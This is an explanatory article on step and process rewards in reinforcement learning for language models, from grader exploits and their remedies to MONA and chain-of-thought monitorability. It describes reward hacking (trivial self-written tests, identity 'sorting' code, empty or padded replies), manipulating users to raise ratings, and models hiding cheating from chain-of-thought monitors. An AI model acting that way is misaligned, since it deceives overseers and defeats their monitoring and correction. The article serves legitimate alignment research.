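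Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer to check a response against. According to *Rubric Dropout*, whose lead author works at the data company Scale AI, developers now commonly use rubrics to train models for these tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges which of them a response meets. A rubric reward therefore adds up many small judgements, as a step reward does.

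### Whether step labels save data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon (the number of steps). This limits how much more data a learner needs when it gets one reward for a whole chain of decisions instead of one for each step.

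*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) spells out the setting. The learner works offline, from responses that some other policy has already written, and those responses must cover what the candidate policies would do. A standard way to measure coverage is the largest ratio

$$C = \max_{\pi,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $d^{\text{off}}$ is the same frequency in the stored data. The theorem needs $C$ to be bounded.

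This condition is hard to meet in written reasoning. The state before the last step contains the whole response so far, so the ratio there compares the probabilities of entire responses. If a better policy is 1.2 times as likely to write each of 40 good steps, the ratio is $1.2^{40}$, or about 1,470. The theorem still applies, but both kinds of learning can require a lot of data when coverage is poor.

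A difference of "polynomial factors" can also be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* derives a gap of order $n/\log n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, which is compatible with the theorem. It puts the saving from step labels at about 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. Both numbers equal $n/\ln n$ when rounded, so the 100-step figure was probably calculated from the formula. The paper recommends step labels only when one can verify that the chain has no redundant steps.

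Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from the algorithms. They also prove that, given a verifier or the ability to sample continuations, a policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward. This supports the progress rewards described earlier, but not a learned grader that merely resembles an advantage function. Neither result covers a policy that searches for the grader's mistakes.

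### Paying for reasoning only in right answers

The simplest way to protect the outcome reward is to ignore the grader whenever the answer is wrong. Posterior-GRPO does this for code. *ReCode* (2025) describes such a rule, which it calls consistency-gated GRPO, with three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\; R_{\text{proc}}$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a learned model's score for the quality of the reasoning. Fluent reasoning adds no reward when the program fails. The model gives one score to the whole reasoning, so the total reward is bounded as long as that score is.

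As with the earlier bonus for well-reasoned right answers, the grader supplies the whole learning signal when every response to a problem is right, so its influence grows as the policy improves. If the policy samples eight responses per problem, all eight are right 0.4 per cent of the time at a success rate of 50 per cent, 43 per cent of the time at 90 per cent, and 66 per cent of the time at 95 per cent. A test that stops while the policy is still weak is therefore poor evidence about hacking later in training. The damage from hacking should stay moderate, because a policy that starts getting answers wrong loses the reasoning bonus along with the outcome reward.

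The gate removes the step signal on problems that the policy never solves, where outcome rewards are weakest. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a step bonus for wrong answers but centres it by subtracting the average bonus of the wrong answers to the same problem. If three wrong answers have step scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their bonuses become +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Wrong answers therefore gain nothing on average, and the grader only ranks them against one another.

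If every answer to a problem is wrong, however, the outcome advantages are all zero, and the policy trains only on the grader's centred bonus. The policy in *Reward Under Attack* was close to this situation because it almost never solved its training problems, and it learned to write a single empty sentence.

### Filtering out disagreements

A grader can also influence training without contributing to the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) proposes a filter called PROF. The policy generates $n$ responses to a problem, and a checker marks each right or wrong. A step grader then scores the responses, adjusting for the number of steps, and the filter keeps $m$ of them. GRPO trains on those $m$ responses with only the checker's verdicts as the reward.

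The filter keeps the mix of right and wrong responses that makes the rewards vary most, which is an even split when possible. Suppose it keeps $m = 4$ of $n = 8$ responses, and six of the eight are right. It keeps both wrong responses and the two right ones whose steps scored best. The filter will therefore probably drop a response that reached the right answer through bad steps.

Of PROF's two versions, PROF-POS keeps a random selection of wrong responses, while PROF-BOTH keeps those with the lowest step scores, on which the grader and the checker agree. PROF-BOTH thus avoids penalizing sound steps in failed solutions, but it also drops wrong responses that the grader mistakenly scores highly. Those responses get no update, when they would otherwise have had an advantage of −1, so PROF-POS is safer in this respect.

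Since the reward is still 0 or 1, no response can gain extra reward by padding. But the grader's bias towards a style can still slowly shape the policy. In the example, a right answer in the style it favours is always kept, whereas random selection would keep it one time in three. Over hundreds of updates that bias could build up in the policy, though only among right answers.

### Retraining the grader during the run

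Training changes how the policy writes, so a grader trained on the old style may misjudge the new one. Liu and colleagues report that many learned reward models lose accuracy when the format of the reasoning changes. Retraining the grader on the policy's latest responses addresses this.

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, retrains the grader alongside the policy and needs no step labels. The grader is a second language model, $\phi$, and the reward for each token is a log-ratio:

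$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\phi(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})}, \qquad \sum_t r_t = \beta \log \frac{\phi(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

If $\phi$ gives a token three times the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward at $\beta = 0.05$ is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the total reward is high for responses with right answers and low for the others. If the policy finds a text that wrongly gets a high total, the checker marks the answer wrong and the next update to $\phi$ lowers that total.

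Only the total of the step rewards has to match the outcome, so two steps with rewards of 1 and 1 fit a right answer as well as two with 5 and −3. Zhang and colleagues, in the work on $h(t)$ described earlier, argue that this leaves the credit for each step ambiguous. When they trained a fixed grader of this type and used it to guide a search on MATH-500, the best accuracy with 100 samples was 52.6 per cent, against 60.1 per cent with an ordinary PRM. If PRIME works well, its updates to the grader must make up for this weakness.

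TANGO uses reinforcement learning to train the policy jointly with a grader that writes out its judgement. The grader earns reward for reaching the right verdict on the final answer. As with PRIME, training checks the grader against known answers, but it could still reach a right verdict through wrong judgements of the steps.

How often the grader is updated matters. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains a grader on one policy's attempts, trains a new policy against that fixed grader, and repeats the cycle. With a grader trained on 10,000 attempts, the step reward on validation tasks kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. According to the paper, the grader may have been trained on too few attempts, or the policy may have drifted too far from them. In the PURE run with doubled step rewards, the collapse took fewer than five updates, so retraining the grader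 only between runs would have been too late to prevent it.

### Tying each step to final success

Conditional reward modelling (CRM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, turns the $h(t)$ described earlier, the chance that step $t$ ruins a sound solution, into a reward:

$$r_t = \log\big(1 - h(t)\big), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S(T)$$

where $S(T)$ is the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. For the earlier example, with $h$ at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the rewards are −0.105, −0.051 and −0.223, and they add up to −0.38, the logarithm of 0.68.

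The team derives this from potential shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. But the potential ends at $\log S(T)$ rather than zero, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, and the policy maximises the grader's estimate of success.

No reward is positive, so filler can't raise the total. The danger is that the policy can avoid most of the penalty by saying almost nothing. A reply of "Thank you." with $h = 0.01$ earns −0.01, far more than the −0.38 that the three-step solution earns.

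The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems, with four responses to each. The first column of figures below averages their results on six mathematics benchmarks. The second leaves out three small competition sets of 30 or 40 problems:

| Reward | All six (%) | Three larger sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| PURE, step scores only | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 52.4 |
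| Checked answers only | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| PRIME | 44.5 | 50.5 |
| PURE with checked answers | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| CRM with checked answers | 49.7 | 55.2 |

CRM did well without using known answers to train the policy. Its lead over checked answers shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.5 on the larger sets, so much of it comes from a few competition problems. CRM alone solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, while CRM with checked answers solved 10, which shows how noisy the small competition sets are. CRM also still relied on known answers indirectly, because its grader was trained on Math-Shepherd labels, which are derived from them.

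The ordinary PRM failed in the way one would expect when positive scores are summed. Its reward rose quickly while the policy wrote long, repetitive responses. When asked for the sum of nine terms of a sequence, one policy started well but then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" over and over.

A fairer comparison takes the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores, so that its rewards, like CRM's, are never positive. The policy trained on these rewards came to write very short responses and scored 71.4 per cent on MATH-500, against 77.8 per cent with CRM. The sign of the reward therefore can't explain why responses didn't become very short with CRM.

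A version of CRM that used $1 - h(t)$ as the reward also produced short responses, although summing positive rewards should favour long ones. Its results were identical to the logarithmic PRM's on four of the six benchmarks, so one of the two table rows may contain an error.

CRM's grader depends on training data that marks the first error. When the team trained it only on right or wrong outcomes, its accuracy at picking the best answer fell from 47.0 per cent with 8 candidates to 38.2 per cent with 128. Majority voting reached 44.8 per cent with 128. More candidates gave the grader more chances to pick a wrong answer that it had scored too highly. With the first error marked in all the data, its accuracy reached 56.6 per cent.

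### Other labels and other targets

Temporal-difference learning trains a grader to be consistent from one step to the next. The target for a step combines the rewards of the next few steps with the grader's own estimate of what follows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use

$$\tilde v_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

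where $V$ is the grader's score. This made the scores smoother, and the average mismatch between neighbouring steps fell from 0.281 to 0.174.

The published settings allow less smoothing than the formula suggests. A correct step gets a reward between 1 and 2, so if the grader looks only one step ahead, the clipped target for a correct step is always 1, as with ordinary labels. The version used for reinforcement learning looks three steps ahead, so a large penalty for a wrong step can also lower the targets of the steps just before it.

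During policy training, the TDRM team took the grader's score near the end of the response and mixed it with the checked answer:

$$R = 0.2\, r_{\text{PRM}} + 0.8\, r_{\text{check}}$$

If the grader's score lies between 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.2 and a right one at least 0.8. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two weights, which would let some wrong answers earn more than right ones, but its analysis uses the weights given here.) Every token in a response gets the same credit, so the step grader acts as an outcome grader.

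The team trained models on 2,500 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for four of them:

| Model | Before | Ordinary PRM only | Checked answers only | TDRM with checked answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 47.6 |
| GLM4-9B | 36.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 39.2 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 49.7 |

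A step grader on its own ruined the weakest model but improved the stronger ones. This fits the evidence that hacking is worst when a policy produces few good solutions for the grader to reward.

The gains from TDRM are less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its whole 2.7-point advantage over checked answers alone comes from four extra problems on AIME 2024, and the averages on the other four benchmarks are level. The main comparison also lacks a run that combines an ordinary PRM with checked answers, so the benefit could come from mixing the rewards rather than from temporal-difference training.

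Changing only the grader's training labels can change which exploit the policy finds. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a grader trained on human labels with one trained without them. Qwen2.5-7B learned to write empty or nonsensical replies when the human-labeled grader supplied the reward. With the other grader, hacking began much later, and the policy ended up writing one step and stopping.

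To find out why, the researchers trained another grader on the PRM800K solutions, using the unsupervised grader's labels instead of the human ones. The empty replies disappeared, and the policy instead put its full solution into one long step. The labels were therefore part of the cause. A grader that reads from left to right can be exploited with empty replies, but the labels it is trained on influence whether such replies score well.

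### Graders that write out their reasoning

A grader can also write an assessment before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues find that such graders usually beat those that output only a number when both start from the same base model. Most of that evidence comes from using graders to choose among answers. In *ScalePRM*'s reinforcement learning experiments, the grader that wrote assessments produced a better policy than plainer versions did, but the policy still gamed it by appending a solved problem.

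The advantage of a grader that reasons in text depends on what it is compared with. In the CRM team's tests on MATH-500, CRM picked a right answer from 16 candidates 56.4 per cent of the time, against 55.2 and 51.2 per cent for two published graders that reason in text. The graders were trained differently, so this doesn't isolate the value of written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning also takes time, and a training run has to grade every response. Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight or cascaded checks when the volume is high, so that the slower grader runs on only some responses.

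Developers can also limit what a grader sees. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write code for web interfaces. One of its judges receives only the user's request and a picture of the resulting page, so success claims in code comments can't influence that judge. The other scores come from fixed programs that analyse the code and from judges that read it.

For mathematics, the same method scores every step after the first error as zero. If the grader finds the error, the policy gains nothing by adding more steps that build on the false result.

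### When many criteria add up

In *Rubric Dropout*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a cheap judge marked as met. Every 20 updates, they graded responses to a separate set of questions with a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score, their measure of true reward, peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent.

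A rubric reward can't exceed 1, but this limit did not prevent over-optimisation. The policy increased its reward by using templates to satisfy generic criteria such as "well-organized". The weaker judge's errors nearly all favoured the policy. At step 600, 41.5 per cent of all the medical criteria passed with the weaker judge but failed with the stronger one, while the reverse happened for 2.5 per cent.

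The proposed remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every update. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the expected advantage before GRPO's rescaling is $1 - f$ times the original. Dropout also adds noise, and it adds the most when an advantage depends on one criterion. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. At $f = 0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 points respectively.

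GRPO's rescaling should strengthen the effect. If responses in a group differ on only one criterion, dropping that criterion makes their rewards equal and all advantages zero, so the criterion influences half the updates. If some responses beat the rest on all four criteria, their rewards still differ unless all four criteria are dropped, which happens one time in sixteen.

The table gives the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B:

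| Training | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, stopping any of these runs at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, and the periodic tests with the stronger judge would have shown when to stop. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria led to a slightly lower score late in training than using the full rubric. Dropping similar criteria as a group helped more than dropping them separately, because no near-copy of a dropped criterion remained to reward the same shortcut. Nearly every setting was run only once, and the stronger judge is also a language model, so small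 differences are uncertain.

### Whether the tests were long enough

Late hacking began near step 240 in the medical run, near step 270 in PURE with step scores alone, and at step 361 in PURE with doubled step scores. A remedy tested for only 100 updates would have looked successful in all three. The CRM paper's description of its training set-up doesn't include the length of its runs, so CRM's stability can't be compared with these step counts. TDRM used only 2,500 problems, and one pass through them in batches of 64 would take about 40 updates. *Rubric Dropout* extended its main runs to two passes through the data, well beyond 600 updates. Dropout kept its advantage, but the true score still ended below its peak.

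| Remedy | Known answers while training the policy | Limit on the reward | Remaining risk in a long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying only in right answers | Needed | Yes, if the grader's score is limited | The grader decides more as the policy solves more |
| Centring among wrong answers | Needed | Wrong answers gain nothing on average | The grader alone directs training on unsolved problems |
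| PROF | Needed | Yes, 0 or 1 | A favoured style spreads among right answers |
| PRIME | Needed | No fixed limit | An exploit spreads faster than the grader learns |
| CRM | Not needed | Never above zero | Short, harmless replies |
| TDRM with checked answers | Needed | Yes, between 0 and 1 | The grader decides alone when all answers are right or all are wrong |
| Rubric dropout | Not needed | Yes, between 0 and 1 | Shortcuts that satisfy many criteria at once |

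## Rewarding the reasoning itself: the safety case for and against

Step rewards have so far been judged mainly by accuracy, but researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, also wanted them because a model rewarded for sound steps has less to gain from reaching a good result by a bad route. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) sets out this argument and tests part of it. In the paper, outcome-based feedback judges only the result, while process-based feedback judges each step.

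An assistant that learns to maximise its users' reported satisfaction over many conversations could raise the total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which is a form of tampering with the feedback. If users instead rate each action on its own, an action may still change what they want, but the higher ratings that follow don't count towards it, so training doesn't reinforce it. Developers could also keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering when they notice it, but any tampering they miss would remain.

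They also argue that process-based feedback selects for reasoning that people understand, because people have to follow a step before they can approve it. An outcome measure can select strategies that nobody understands. Having to follow each step also makes process-based feedback harder to provide. Software can improve a chip layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

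The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Annotators looked for wrong steps in solutions that had reached the right answer. One such solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12 face masks.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer (%) | Right answer with a wrong step (%) |
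| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Outcome grader's scores | Outcome grader | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then outcome grader's scores | Outcome grader | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then step grader's scores | Step grader | 12.9 | 3.8 |

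The first two rows fit the argument. Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. The step-error rates are noisy because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The rate in the second row is 4.8 per cent if both annotators had to find an error and 18.0 per cent if one was enough.

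A grader trained only on whether final answers were right closed most of the gap. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In ProcessBench, solutions that reached the right answer to hard problems often contained wrong steps, so the finding may not carry over to such problems.

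Mathematics is also an easy test of the safety argument, because a false step usually makes a right answer less likely. In conversations with users, manipulation can improve a model's chance of a good rating.

### A negative alignment tax

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.) made a stronger claim. The paper called process supervision "inherently safer" because the method directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, instead of using the outcome as a stand-in for good behaviour. Safer methods can reduce performance, and this loss, called an alignment tax, discourages developers from adopting them. The paper reported a negative alignment tax for process supervision, meaning that it improved performance.

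Those results came from choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues' step grader picked a right answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over an outcome grader widened as the number of candidates grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader picked right answers 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for the outcome grader. The two graders were trained on different data, but the step grader also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Lightman and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they measured the alignment tax only for selection. They also said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

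The alignment tax, meaning the performance lost by using a safer method, has varied widely in training. PURE models trained on step scores alone, using the minimum rule, did about as well as those trained on checked answers. Gao and colleagues' model lost more than half its accuracy when the step scores were summed.

The safety half of the claim has held up less well, because a learned grader usually replaces the people who were meant to endorse each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such graders make rewards gameable again at the step level, a problem that checking answers had removed. It proposes replacing them with programmed checks derived from each operation's declared input and output types. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step graders improve credit assignment but considers them unsafe as the main reward, because policies learn to exploit their quirks.

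Many of the remedies that kept training stable also added a reward for checked answers, or rewarded steps only when the answer was right. In mathematics this does little harm, because a right answer is most of what the developer wants. In the satisfaction example, rewarding the outcome would bring back the incentive to manipulate users. The combination of step and outcome rewards that works best for accuracy therefore loses part of the original safety argument.

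### Paying each step for its own prospects

The tampering argument requires more than a score for every step. It also requires that later rewards do not flow back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this requirement explicit. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, pays for each step once, when the policy takes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_t$ to maximise

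$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

while MONA maximises only

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's chances of success. Because the optimisation is short-sighted, the foresight has to come from the overseer, and the policy learns only those long-term plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

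In the earlier response with step scores of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.4, summing gives returns of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4, so the first step loses credit for the error that follows it. Under MONA, each step's credit is its own score. This also changes the incentive to pad. When the policy can write either a useful step scored 0.9 or a filler step scored 0.6, summing rewards it for writing both, while MONA compares the two at that moment and favours the useful step. But if the filler scored 0.98, MONA would favour the filler, and might do so again at the next step. The approval score therefore has to measure how much a step improves the prospects of success, which for filler is zero.

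Potential shaping can add similar judgements to the reward, but they cancel over a full return and leave the average update unchanged. MONA's return stops after one step, so the judgements still affect the update.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

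Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a test reward of $q$, and the code passes 70 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring code length, ordinary training gives the test-writing step a return of $q + 0.7$ for thorough tests and $q + 1.0$ for trivial ones. MONA gives it $q$ either way, so training no longer favours trivial tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the call to the sorting function also made the code eight characters shorter, which added 0.016 to the reward. Across ten random seeds, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, which used the same scores, but did worse on good-quality held-out tests.

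The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer. Each step was also a whole turn of up to 4,096 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about single lines of reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues had already tried a short-sighted rule, applied one line at a time. In their runs with the step grader, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest score, for up to 15 steps. The policy then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Many later runs kept the step scores but passed the scores of later steps back to earlier ones, which dropped the credit rule that the tampering argument depends on. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way learns a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward,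 so it can still learn harmful strategies that no overseer detects.

#### Where the approval may come from

MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. This rules out Math-Shepherd labels, which come from finishing the solution and checking the answer. It also rules out the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues. These credit each step only for its own progress, as MONA does, but they measure progress by how often another model actually succeeds.

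Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of approval by having a frozen model finish the task and basing the approval on its result. Multi-step reward hacking returned because the policy learned to set up the frozen model's decision. Approval avoids this problem when it comes from people or from a model that predicts usefulness without seeing the result, though the policy can still learn to impress the overseer.

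MONA doesn't address hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could have hard-coded the expected outputs in its second turn. An empty opening sentence that a grader overrates is also a one-step hack. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

#### The cost in capability

If the overseer's approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If it equals an expert's value function, the resulting policy gets at least as much reward on average as the expert. MONA loses performance when the policy could do something useful whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

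Suppose a familiar step leads to success 60 per cent of the time and an unusual one 95 per cent of the time. The overseer can't see how to continue from the unusual step and estimates its chance of success at 30 per cent. MONA then trains the policy to take the familiar step, and the policy succeeds 35 percentage points less often than it could. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder.

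Lower reward doesn't always mean a worse policy. In another task used to test MONA, legitimate information predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time, and information the model was supposed to ignore predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without the forbidden information was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it, but the extra reward came from using the forbidden information.

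The results of Uesato and colleagues suggest that rewarding each line of a mathematical solution separately modestly reduces accuracy. With one greedy answer per problem, their step-by-step method had an error rate of 34.4 per cent, against 31.2 per cent for training on an outcome grader's scores for whole solutions. When graders chose among 96 answers, the two methods had almost the same error rate. The step grader had learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions, so its quality may explain the gap just as well as the rule for assigning credit does.

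Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems, where developers might no longer be able to detect and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm. They thought developers could still do so with the systems of January 2025, and didn't recommend MONA for those.

### When the text is also evidence

A person or a program can also read a chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating or deceiving someone. If training rewards the text for looking acceptable, the policy can increase its reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does.

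Suppose a model earns an extra reward of 1 for cheating and a penalty of 3 for writing about it in its chain of thought. Cheating openly then earns −2, not cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. A heavier penalty lowers only the reward for cheating openly. The penalty would reduce cheating if the model had to work out the plan in writing in order to cheat. For simpler forms of cheating, it mainly removes the written evidence.

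The text then becomes weaker evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of responses cheat and 80 per cent of those admit it in the reasoning. A monitor that catches every admission flags 4 per cent of responses, and about 1 per cent of those it passes cheat. If training cuts the admission rate to 10 per cent without reducing cheating, the monitor flags only 0.5 per cent of responses, and about 4.5 per cent of those it passes cheat. The developer sees far fewer flags and may conclude that the model cheats less.

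In one of the MONA experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced text that satisfied a monitor, but the model's decisions still depended on what the monitor was meant to exclude. The experiment is only weak evidence that the penalty caused this, because the result was much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

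Uesato and colleagues warned that a written chain of thought need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Process supervision acts on the written steps, so the safety argument holds only if those steps match the internal reasoning.

Not grading the reasoning has risks too. Lightman and colleagues expected process supervision to make reasoning easier to interpret, and the face-mask solution shows how little sense the reasoning can make when only the answer is graded. But readable reasoning isn't necessarily honest, and a grader can test readability much more easily than honesty.

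### Solutions for readers and private reasoning

The case for step rewards often concerns solutions written for a reader, while the case against grading reasoning often concerns the private text a model writes while working towards its response. A worked solution in a textbook is part of the product. If a step is wrong, the student learns something wrong, so it makes sense to grade each step even when the answer is right. A developer who wants to use private reasoning as evidence about the model has reason not to reward it for how it looks.

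In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the model's line-by-line solution was also its reasoning, because it had no separate place to think. Newer reasoning models separate their reasoning from their response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes models that can write a long internal chain of thought before they respond to the user, and that learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A developer could grade the steps of such a model's response without showing the grader its private reasoning.

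This separation is imperfect because the same network writes both texts, so habits learned in the graded response may spread to the private reasoning. Under basic GRPO, the reward for the response also changes the probability of every private token before it. That reward favours reasoning that leads to good responses, but the grader can't reward particular wording in text it never receives.

Some rewards for private reasoning also threaten its value as evidence more than others. SHAPE rewards a stretch of reasoning if the model answers correctly more often after it, regardless of the wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues give a bonus for well-reasoned answers, based on a grader's opinion of the text's coherence and structure. If that bonus were applied to a private chain of thought, it would put much more direct pressure on how the reasoning reads than SHAPE does.

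### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI says in an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning to preserve monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines this as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as deception. As worded, the commitment doesn't rule out rewarding a chain of thought for other qualities, such as clarity.

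The same announcement disclosed a limited amount of accidental grading that affected released models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders were language models that scored transcripts, and those scores fed into the reward. Such a grader can put pressure on the chain of thought even if nobody asks it to judge that part, because anything in the transcript may influence its score.

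OpenAI fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence that monitorability had degraded. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agreed with the analysis. The finding is reassuring about those models, but the grading was limited and accidental, so the finding is only weak evidence about what deliberate grading throughout a long run would do.

OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax, which is positive, unlike the negative tax reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

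Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which trained the models. It has released evaluation datasets and reference code so that others can make the same measurements, though some of its tests rely on private data. It has also added monitorability results to the published safety reports of several earlier models.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company tests monitorability during training and before deployment, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Training the reasoning to look harmless could undermine such monitoring, so the risk is greater for developers that rely on it more.
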